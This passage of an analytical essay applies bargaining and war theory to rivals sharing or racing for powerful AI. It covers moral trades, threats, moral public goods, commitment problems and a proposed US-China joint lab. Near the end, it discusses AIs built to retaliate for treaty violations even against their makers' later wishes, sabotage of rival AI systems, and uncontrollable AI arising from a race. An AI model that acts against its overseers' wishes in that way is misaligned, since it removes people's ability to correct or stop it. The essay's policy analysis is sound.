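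Suppose that A and B each have 50 units out of 100, and that B's painless algorithm needs 2 percent more resources for the same work. If A gives B one unit in return for switching to it, B can do with 51 units what it did before with 50, so its utility stays at 0.71. A's utility rises from −0.09 to 0.70, because A loses only a fiftieth of its share and the harm is gone. Negative utilitarians can make such offers more easily than most, since, as Tomasik points out, they aren't trying to fill the cosmos with anything and need only enough computing power to work out how to reduce suffering.

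Who has to compensate whom depends on where the bargaining starts. If the shares come without limits, A has to compensate B for stopping. If they come with a ban, B has to compensate A for an exemption, and A may refuse any offer.

Moral trades also take more trust than ordinary trades. *Counterfactual Trust* (2014), a blog post about Ord's work, starts with the worry that the other side won't do what it promised. The title refers to a subtler worry, that the other side would have done it without the trade. For example, if Paul was about to give up meat anyway, Victoria's money doesn't help any animals.

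When neither limits nor payments work, the principals can choose a hybrid outcome instead of separate shares, as Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists do. Neither side then has to tolerate a territory run entirely on the other's principles.

### Threats

Compensating people for stopping a cruel practice gives others a reason to start one. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe Bob, who cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can commit to mistreating huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether or not he agrees, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whereas both sides of an ordinary trade can agree that it did no damage.

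Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob loves or to withhold something good. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry less about these threats, because she can usually get more leverage for the same sacrifice by threatening a specific harm. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* adds that groups might make such threats credible with binding commitments, or by modifying themselves so that they would carry them out.

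If everyone always gave in to threats, the animals would be safe and Bob would only be poor. The larger danger is that someone mistakes a real threat for a bluff, refuses to give in, and the threat is carried out. Forethought considers a future in which executed threats use up 1 percent of all resources. If bad things count as much as good ones, the worst threats reduce the value of the future by only 2 percentage points, one for the good those resources would have done and one for the harm they do instead. But if bad things count 100 times as much, the future is worse than nothing. The table extends this calculation, with a future free of threats worth 100.

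| Resources spent on executed threats | Bad counts the same as good | Bad counts 10 times as much | Bad counts 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.8 | 98.9 | 89.9 |
| 1% | 98 | 89 | −1 |
| 5% | 90 | 45 | −405 |

A party doesn't have to be a pessimist to have a weight of 100. Some moral views give suffering far more weight than happiness, but it may also turn out that a given amount of resources can produce much more of something terrible than of anything good. On other views, there is a limit to how good the world can get but none to how bad, and no amount of good cancels the bad.

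Threats fit awkwardly into the model of harm because they cause harm only when both parties have a share. Alice doesn't value animal suffering in itself, so if she controlled everything, she would have nobody to extort and no reason to hurt animals. If *q* is the chance that she carries out a threat under an even split and *k* is the harm to Bob if she does, then *h*(½) is *q* × *k* and *h*(1) is 0. With square-root utility, Bob prefers the split to the coin flip only if *q* × *k* is below 0.21. If an executed threat would be ten times as bad for him as full control would be good, a chance of about 2 percent is enough to cancel the gain from compromise, even before counting what he loses when he gives in.

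This argument is conditional, and nobody has a good estimate of *q*. Little has been published about threats, partly because people fear that explaining them will encourage them. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't looked into the subject deeply. They think preventing threats is worth considerable sacrifice, but they aren't confident that the law can do it. Legal systems already punish extortion and void some contracts signed under duress, but they don't rule out every threat that destroys value, which suggests that it is hard to define which threats to ban. It also isn't obvious that all sides would agree to a legal system that prevented threats, or that it would last.

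The danger of threats is a reason for principals who share an AI not to divide it into shares that they run independently, since each could use its share to threaten the others. If they instead keep one AI under a policy that forbids it to make or carry out threats, none of them can use it that way, though any of them could still make threats during the negotiations to get better terms.

### A good that everyone values a little

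Caring about what happens in other people's shares can also make compromise far more attractive. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) is about things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming or poverty in distant countries. Each person may care too little to pay for them alone, but everyone may be better off if they all pay.

The economist Milton Friedman made this point about charity in 1962. The term "moral public good" comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In *Moral public goods*, he imagines a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares about all the peasants together as much as about themselves. Everyone's welfare is the logarithm of their income, so a coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble. But a noble cares a million times less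 about any one peasant than about themselves, so a noble who gives away a coin gains the equivalent of only a hundredth of a coin. If all thousand nobles give a coin each, every noble loses one coin and gains the equivalent of ten.

Forethought's main example has a million people who each own a distant galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with "consensium", the name for whatever best satisfies the values they all share, perhaps civilizations of happy, flourishing people. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium. Returns are linear, so the options are worth this much to each person:

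partition, each for themselves: 1

lottery for all the galaxies: 1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 1

everyone makes consensium: 1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000

The partition and the lottery are equally good, as they always are when returns are linear and no one cares about anyone else's share. Pooling is a thousand times better than either. Few other compromises gain nearly as much. If two people with linear returns each own a galaxy, filling both galaxies with a hybrid of their aims can at most double what each person gets. A hundredfold gain would require a hybrid that was nearly perfect by the standards of a hundred different value systems.

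A second example adds ordinary needs. Ten billion people share $100 trillion, and each has the utility function

√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

where *x* is what they spend on food, shelter and comforts, *y* is what they spend on simulations of themselves, and *g* is what everyone together spends on consensium. Forethought works out the spending in each case. The last column adds each person's expected utility, on the assumption that the losers of a lottery get nothing.

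| Arrangement | Basic needs | Own simulations | Consensium | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person controls everything, chosen by lot | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 | 250 |
| Even split, everyone spends separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 | 260 |
| Even split, everyone coordinates | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 505 |

Someone who spends alone stops buying basics at $400, because beyond that another dollar of basics adds less utility than the 0.025 that a dollar of simulations adds. If everyone coordinates, each dollar a person gives to consensium brings in ten billion dollars, which adds 0.05 to that person's utility. That is twice what a dollar of simulations adds, so nobody buys simulations, and people stop buying basics at $100.

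These gains depend on the number of principals. When *n* equal principals with linear returns each value the common good at a fraction *m* of their own private aims, pooling beats both the partition and the lottery only if *n* × *m* is above 1. In the last example, *m* is one in five billion, so pooling is better only with more than five billion people. Two principals who share an AI would each have to value the common good more than half as much as their own aims, and nine founding countries more than a ninth as much.

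People may also pool their resources at the wrong level. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values benefits to the nation at 0.01 per unit and consensium at 0.0001. Pooling with a billion fellow nationalists raises the first figure to 10 million, while pooling with all ten billion people raises the second to only 1 million, so the nationalist will choose the nation. Other groups might agree on something that outsiders consider worthless or cruel, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. A group with one shared good also has shared fears, which makes it easier to threaten as a whole.

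The theory may also be wrong about how people spend. People rarely give much more to charity when they learn that it does far more good than they had thought, which suggests that many set aside a fixed fraction of their money for good causes, regardless of how much good it does. If so, the multiplier from pooling would not increase spending on the common good.

Even people who would gain enormously if everyone contributed have a reason not to contribute themselves. In the million-person example, someone who keeps their own galaxy while everyone else makes consensium gets about 1,001 instead of the 1,000 they would get by joining in. Forethought tested contracts that take effect only if at least 90 percent of people sign. With 1,000 people who value consensium at 1 percent of their own simulations, such a contract succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value it at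 0.001 percent, it almost never does, although success would bring each signer $900 worth of benefits for $1. Requiring every signature removes the incentive to leave contributing to others, but then a single refusal voids the contract. For large populations, Forethought therefore prefers governments that can tax.

A handful of principals could use the unanimous contract. None of them could expect the others to go ahead without them, and once they had all signed, the AI would use the pooled resources as agreed, so nobody could secretly hold some back. But the fewer principals there are, the more each has to care about the common good for pooling to be worthwhile.

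## What happens without agreement: costly conflict instead of a fair lottery

A fair lottery wastes no resources, and everyone accepts its odds. Rivals who fail to agree about a powerful AI are unlikely to hold one. They may instead race to build their own, sabotage each other's data centres, or go to war. Scholars of war therefore object to comparing a compromise with a fair lottery, and they are probably right about an AI that nobody has built yet. A compromise looks better when compared with conflict, because conflict is worse for both sides than a lottery with the same odds. But whatever pushes rivals into conflict also makes a compromise harder to reach and to keep.

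### A lottery that burns part of the prize

Fearon models war as a lottery with a price. Two states, A and B, disagree about something that they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A takes all of it with probability *p* and B takes all of it otherwise. Fighting costs them *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ, whoever wins. If the whole prize is worth 1 and utility is linear, the war is worth

*p* − *c*ᴬ to A, and 1 − *p* − *c*ᴮ to B

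A prefers any share above *p* − *c*ᴬ to war, and B prefers any division that gives A less than *p* + *c*ᴮ. The shares between these limits form the bargaining range, whose width is the sum of the two costs.

In Fearon's example, two parties can divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth ½ × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them between $30 and $70. Risk aversion widens this range. The table shows what each side could get from a split that both prefer to the gamble, for a lottery in which neither side gives up anything to take part and for a war in which each side gives up a fifth of the value of winning.

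| Utility | Free draw at even odds | War at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | $25 to $75 | $9 to $91 |
| Linear | None, though $50 is equally good | $30 to $70 |
| Square of the amount | None | None |

Parties with linear returns gain from a split if the alternative is war, but not if it is a fair lottery. Even two parties who like risk as much as those in the last row would prefer an even split to war if the damage each suffered from fighting exceeded a quarter of the value of winning, though they would prefer a coin toss to either.

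Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the stakes. A state with little to win has high costs in this sense, even if it expects little damage. In a conflict over a powerful AI, the stakes could be enormous. If the prize is most of the resources humanity will ever have, the damage from a war that ruined both countries for a generation might equal only a tiny fraction of it, so the costs of fighting would add little to the bargaining range. Most of the range would then have to come from diminishing returns, unless the conflict could also destroy the prize, for example by leading both sides to build an AI that neither can control.

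Tomasik asks why, if such deals always exist, animals and people so often fail to make them. Two evenly matched bull seals could share a harem of 100 cows equally and avoid injuries from fighting. In 2008 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that charities on opposite sides of the gun-control debate cancel out part of their spending and give the money to a cause they both support. Tomasik knew of no organisation that did this.

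### Secrets that nobody can afford to tell

Part of Fearon's answer is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reason to lie about them. Suppose that two states with linear utility dispute 100 units, and that each would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting, whoever won. The first state makes a single offer, and the second either accepts it or fights. The second has a 60 percent chance of winning if its forces are strong and a 30 percent chance if they are weak, and only it knows which.

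A strong rival would accept 50 units and a weak one would accept 20. If the first state offers 50, it keeps the other 50 for certain. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when its rival is weak, but when its rival is strong it ends up in a war worth 30 to it. If it thinks both cases are equally likely, the low offer is worth 55 on average, so it offers 20 and accepts an even chance of war. Powell describes this as a trade-off between risk and return. A strong rival can't prevent the war by announcing that it is strong, because a weak one would announce the same thing.

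The result depends on the first state's attitude to risk. If both states have square-root utility, and war still lowers a state's utility by a tenth of the value of complete victory, a strong rival would settle for 25 units. Offering 25 lets the first state keep 75 for certain, which is worth 0.87 to it. Offering the least that a weak rival would accept is worth 0.64 on average. The first state therefore offers 25 units, and there is no war.

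Fearon's historical case is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. In 1903 Japan repeatedly offered Russia compromises over Korea and Manchuria. The Tsar and his advisers refused them, largely because they thought Japan too weak to attack. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. Japan could not persuade the Russians by telling them this, because they had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win might have made the plan fail.

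An AI developer with a secret breakthrough would be in a similar position, because describing the breakthrough in enough detail to convince others might give it away.

### When both sides expect to win

If each side in the $100 example is sure it will win, each values war at $80 and no division can satisfy both. Talks can also fail when the sides are less confident. With linear utility, an even split fails once both sides put their own chance of winning above 50 percent if the draw is free, or above 70 percent if conflict costs each side $20.

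With diminishing returns, it takes much more of this kind of mutual optimism to prevent a deal. For the race in which the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1, the next table shows how confident of winning both sides must be before they reject 5,000 units each. In the last column, the race destroys a fifth of what each side would otherwise get.

| Utility | Both reject an even split above | The same, if the race destroys a fifth |
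|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% | 62% |
| Square root | 70% | 79% |
| Logarithm | 92% | 95% |

Two governments with logarithmic utility could both prefer to share even if each were 90 percent sure of winning, though both estimates can't be right. Each would demand only 3,981 units, so the total would easily cover both demands.

It is less clear how such disagreements arise. Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi in arguing that two fully rational parties with the same information would give the same odds, so a disagreement requires either secrets or mistakes. If secrets were the usual cause, a rival's refusal to back down would be evidence that it was stronger than expected, and rational leaders would lower their estimates of their own chances. Fearon knows of no clear case in which leaders reasoned this way during a crisis. This suggests that the disagreements come from ordinary overconfidence,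 or from analysts facing a question too complicated for them. Forecasting who will win an AI race is at least as hard as forecasting who will win a war, and neither side has been in an AI race before.

### When the balance of power is about to change

A deal can fail even when both sides know everything and agree on the odds. Suppose two states divide an income of 10 units a year and value each year's income at 90 percent of the previous year's, which makes the whole stream worth 100. A war would cost each side 20 and give the winner all the income from then on. Each state has an even chance of winning today, but from next year one of them will have an 80 percent chance.

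A war today is worth 30 to each state and a permanent even split is worth 50, so both would prefer the split. But next year the rising state could expect 80 − 20 = 60 from a war, so it would no longer settle for 50. The declining state could expect 20 − 20 = 0, so it would have no reason to resist if the rising state took the entire income. The most the rising state can hand over before then is this year's 10 units. The declining state would get 10 from peace and 30 from war, so it attacks now. In this example, it would attack if its rival's chance of winning were going to rise above 58 percent.

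The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even though neither side is greedy or misinformed. Fearon finds some of this reasoning among German leaders in 1914, who worried about the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war but wasn't the only cause of the war.

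A concession can shift the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. According to Fearon, this problem arises only if the smallest possible transfer changes the military odds a lot. If the two sides can trade in small pieces, they can keep adjusting. Rivals can hand over computing time an hour at a time, for example. A copy of a leading AI model is more like the islands, because the side that receives it gets everything at once and the transfer can't be undone.

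Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power explain both kinds of failure, as well as pre-emptive attacks, in which whoever strikes first gains an advantage. Suppose that each side in the $100 example has a 75 percent chance of winning if it attacks first. Each then needs at least $55 to keep the peace, but there is only $100 to divide. The arithmetic is the same as for mutual optimism, except that here both sides are right about their chances. Powell adds that war can also be better than peace when deterrence is expensive. If each side has to spend $25 of its $50 on deterring the other, peace is worth only $25 to each, less than the $30 that war is worth.

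Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, apply this reasoning to AI. A country that falls behind may see a preventive attack as its last chance to stop its rival from gaining permanent military supremacy.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper on whether the future will belong to one superintelligent AI or several, look at the same contest from the leader's side. In their simplest model, the leader can disable its rival if its attack takes less time than the rival's delay plus the time the rival needs to build a defence. If an attack takes about 6 days, a defence takes 3 and the rival is 60 days behind, the leader is almost certain to succeed. If an attack takes 30 days and the rival is 15 days behind, the leader almost always fails. They doubt bargaining would help the rival, because the leader could take its concessions and still gain by attacking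 afterwards. They allow that this might change if the gains from trade were large or if the AIs had been designed to keep their word. Their numbers are only illustrative, but the model shows that the length of the lead can matter more than the odds at any one moment.

### Why waiting costs something, and who gains by it

If changing odds make bargains fail, rivals should bargain before the odds change. Forethought offers a proof that the gain from a deal can be expected to shrink with time. In its example, where both countries have logarithmic utility and the United States has a probability *p* of winning the race, the surplus left after each side gets its minimum is

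10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*))

On a graph, the surplus is a hump that peaks at even odds. News will move *p* up or down, but a rational forecaster can't expect it to move in a particular direction, since anyone who expected good news would already have raised their estimate. The average of tomorrow's possible values of *p* is therefore today's value. Because the curve is concave, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of tomorrow's possible surpluses is no higher than today's surplus.

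This holds even if the odds are already lopsided and news could bring them closer to even. Suppose that the United States has an 80 percent chance today, and that news next year is equally likely to move it to 65 or 95 percent. Suppose also that whenever the countries make a deal, each gets its minimum plus half the surplus.

| When they make the deal | Chance that the US wins | Surplus | US share | Chinese share |
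|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 80% | 8,409 | 5,789 | 4,211 |
| Next year, after news that favours China | 65% | 9,577 | 5,186 | 4,814 |
| Next year, after news that favours the US | 95% | 3,689 | 8,154 | 1,846 |
| Average of next year's deals | 80% | 6,633 | 6,670 | 3,330 |

The country that is ahead gains by waiting, while the country that is behind wants to sign at once. For the United States, the gamble on next year's terms is as good as 6,503 units for certain, more than the 5,789 it would get today. For China, the gamble is worth only 2,981. But China can offer the United States better terms now. Any deal today that gives the United States between 6,503 and 7,019 units is better for both countries than waiting, so both should sign early.

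Although the surplus shrinks, delay doesn't destroy resources as long as the countries eventually reach a deal, because a late deal still divides all 10,000 units. But waiting makes the terms uncertain. The argument is the original proof again, since each country can have for certain today the share it would get on average by waiting. It also depends on how the countries bargain. If they always divided resources in proportion to the odds, the United States would get 8,000 units today and either 6,500 or 9,500 next year, so a risk-averse leader would prefer to sign now even without an extra payment.

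Both countries also have to receive the same information. A government that secretly knows its scientists are close to a breakthrough has good reason to delay an agreement, and the delay gives a rival that notices it reason to worry.

Forethought takes seriously a more general argument for patience, that people who sign early may not understand what they are giving away. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A small group of insiders ended up with the wealth. A government that gave up most of a future it could barely imagine might regret the bargain in the same way, even if it had judged the odds correctly.

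### Holding the leader to its promise

A side that accepts an early deal may break it later if its chance of winning rises. Suppose that the United States accepts 6,503 units and then pulls ahead, and that breaking the deal would leave it with either 10,000 units or 1. It would break the deal once its chance of winning passed 95 percent if its utility were logarithmic, but 65 percent if its utility were linear. Diminishing returns therefore make a deal easier to keep as well as to reach. But an AI that improves quickly could raise one side's chance above 95 percent, and sanctions or a bad reputation would hardly matter to a state that expected to dominate everyone else.

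Forethought considers several ways to prevent this. One is balanced growth, in which the two powers expand in step and punish each other's small violations before they become large ones. Suppose each side gets 5 units a year by cooperating, and a cheat gets 8 for one year and only 3 a year after that. Neither side gains by cheating if it values each year's income at 60 percent or more of the previous year's. The American and Soviet nuclear arms treaties used a similar logic, with satellites and inspectors to detect violations.

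The scheme fails if a single violation can be decisive. If cheating gives one side a 60 percent chance of eliminating the other and taking all 10 units a year for good, it is worth more than cooperation however patient the two sides are. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Threats of later punishment don't help, because a side that has been eliminated can't carry them out. Tomasik is more hopeful. He accepts that the final step of a race to AGI is a one-off choice, but points out that the two sides face many smaller choices on the way and can learn to cooperate there. That habit may not last through the final step.

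Mutual vulnerability is meant to keep any one violation from being decisive. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear weapons, so neither superpower could attack without expecting retaliation. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed an AI version called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each side keeps the ability to disable the other's systems. The leading side would then need a much larger advantage before it made sense to break the deal. Goldstein and Salib note that experts strongly disagree about whether a country could disable a rival's AI without starting a full-scale war. Forethought worries that a country might secretly assemble what it needs to break away.

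The parties could also sign a first treaty that covers only the resources they expect to use in the next 20 years, and negotiate over the rest later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources would be worth. But an expiry date gives each side a reason to race for a stronger position before the next talks. If one side is far ahead by then, the new terms will favor it, and the weaker side will have lost most of the insurance it wanted from a deal.

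AI might make stronger promises possible. Each country could build an AI that would retaliate in proportion to any violation, even if its makers no longer wanted it to. Or each could install a system that would damage its own economy if the country broke the agreement. Inspectors would have to confirm that the other country's system worked as promised, which may be no easier than monitoring its laboratories. The two countries could instead build a neutral AI-controlled force to police the treaty, but a force strong enough to do that would also be extremely valuable to anyone who captured it. Forethought hopes that designing the force jointly could make it tamper-proof, but no one has built anything like it.

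Goldstein and Salib would rather remove the race. They reject disarmament because countries that give up advanced AI would lose the medicines and wealth it could produce, whereas countries that give up missiles can spend the money on hospitals. They also reject a simple promise to share models, since either country could secretly build a better model and share an inferior one.

Their alternative is a joint laboratory, which they suggest calling OpenSeek, after OpenAI and its Chinese competitor DeepSeek. Both governments would direct their AI investment to it, so that it had the world's best researchers and largest supply of computing power. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese one. The countries would also split the computing power for running these models roughly equally, because a model is of little use to a country that can run only a ten-thousandth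 as many copies as its rival.

In the terms used for other compromises, this plan is part hybrid and part partition. The countries share the expensive base model, since one country's use leaves no less for the other, and divide the computing power, which only one can use at a time. As Goldstein and Salib partly recognise, the plan works only while the joint laboratory stays ahead of every other, and a country that secretly kept its best researchers and chips at home would bring back the problem they see in promises to share. Hiding a rival to the world's largest computing project would at least be harder than hiding a better version of a model.

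The country that is ahead also has to find an equal split attractive. By the figures for mutual optimism, a leader with square-root utility would refuse half once its chance of winning passed 70 percent. A joint laboratory is therefore easiest to set up while the race is close. Once one country is far enough ahead, it will want more than half of the computing power.

Forethought is unsure whether any mix of these measures could enforce a deal between great powers, but is "more hopeful than not". That hope seems reasonable if the deal leaves both sides able to retaliate, but optimistic if it depends on untested machines.

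### Rivals who take turns in power

Political parties in a democracy are a more familiar case of rivals who compromise without an outside enforcer. In 1988 the economist Alberto Alesina showed how two parties with different aims can settle on moderate policies even though nothing binds the winner of an election to its promises. In a single election, the winner would carry out its favourite policy. When the parties expect to compete repeatedly, each can moderate its policies in office on the understanding that the other will do the same. A party that breaks the understanding can expect no moderation from its rival when it next loses.

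Avinash Dixit, Gene Grossman and Faruk Gul developed a related model in 2000, in which the party in power divides a fixed sum in each period and power changes hands by chance. In a simple version, suppose that the sum is 1, both parties have square-root utility, and each has an even chance of holding power in every term. Each party's average utility per term is then 0.5 if the winner always takes everything and about 0.71 if they always share equally.

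The party in power can break the compromise by taking everything now, which is worth 1, but it then gets an average of only 0.5 a term afterwards. It keeps to the compromise if it values the next term at least 59 percent as much as the current one. With linear utility it never does, because sharing is worth no more to it than taking turns to grab everything. So the compromise holds only if the parties are risk-averse as well as patient.

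It also needs a real prospect of losing power. The table shows how much the parties must value the next term, as a percentage of the current one, to keep sharing equally.

| Chance that the party in power keeps it next term | Value of the next term needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 59% |
| 90% | 88% |
| 99% | 99% |
| 100% | No value is enough |

Unequal sharing can help a strong incumbent cooperate. If the party in power has a 90 percent chance of keeping it and takes 70 percent of the resources, the required value falls from 88 to 81 percent. Dixit and his co-authors likewise found that a party's share in the best sustainable compromise depends on its strength and on who has recently held power.

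Principals who share an AI could copy this by giving one of them control for a year at a time, by lot or in rotation, and expecting each to treat the others well while in charge. They would need to be sure that each turn would end. A principal that could use its turn to make its control permanent would be in the last row of the table, and the others would know it.

### What governments have agreed to so far

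In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold further talks about AI, but they did not agree to share an AI system. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The two countries set up a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

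On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what he expected from the next round of talks, due that month in Shenzhen. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the countries would compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in command of them, but they would continue to compete for the lead. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week after Bessent's speech, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

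None of these terms gives either country a share of the other's models, computing power or future income, or stops the country that is ahead from using its lead. They could still make a later bargain easier. If the two governments learn to test models in the same way, they may disagree less about who is ahead, and a timely warning could keep an accident from looking like an attack.

Some friendlier parties have agreed to share ownership, such as Canada and the companies that invested with it in Cohere. These partners had little reason to fear that one of them would use Cohere's models to dominate the rest, so they could rely on ordinary contracts and courts.
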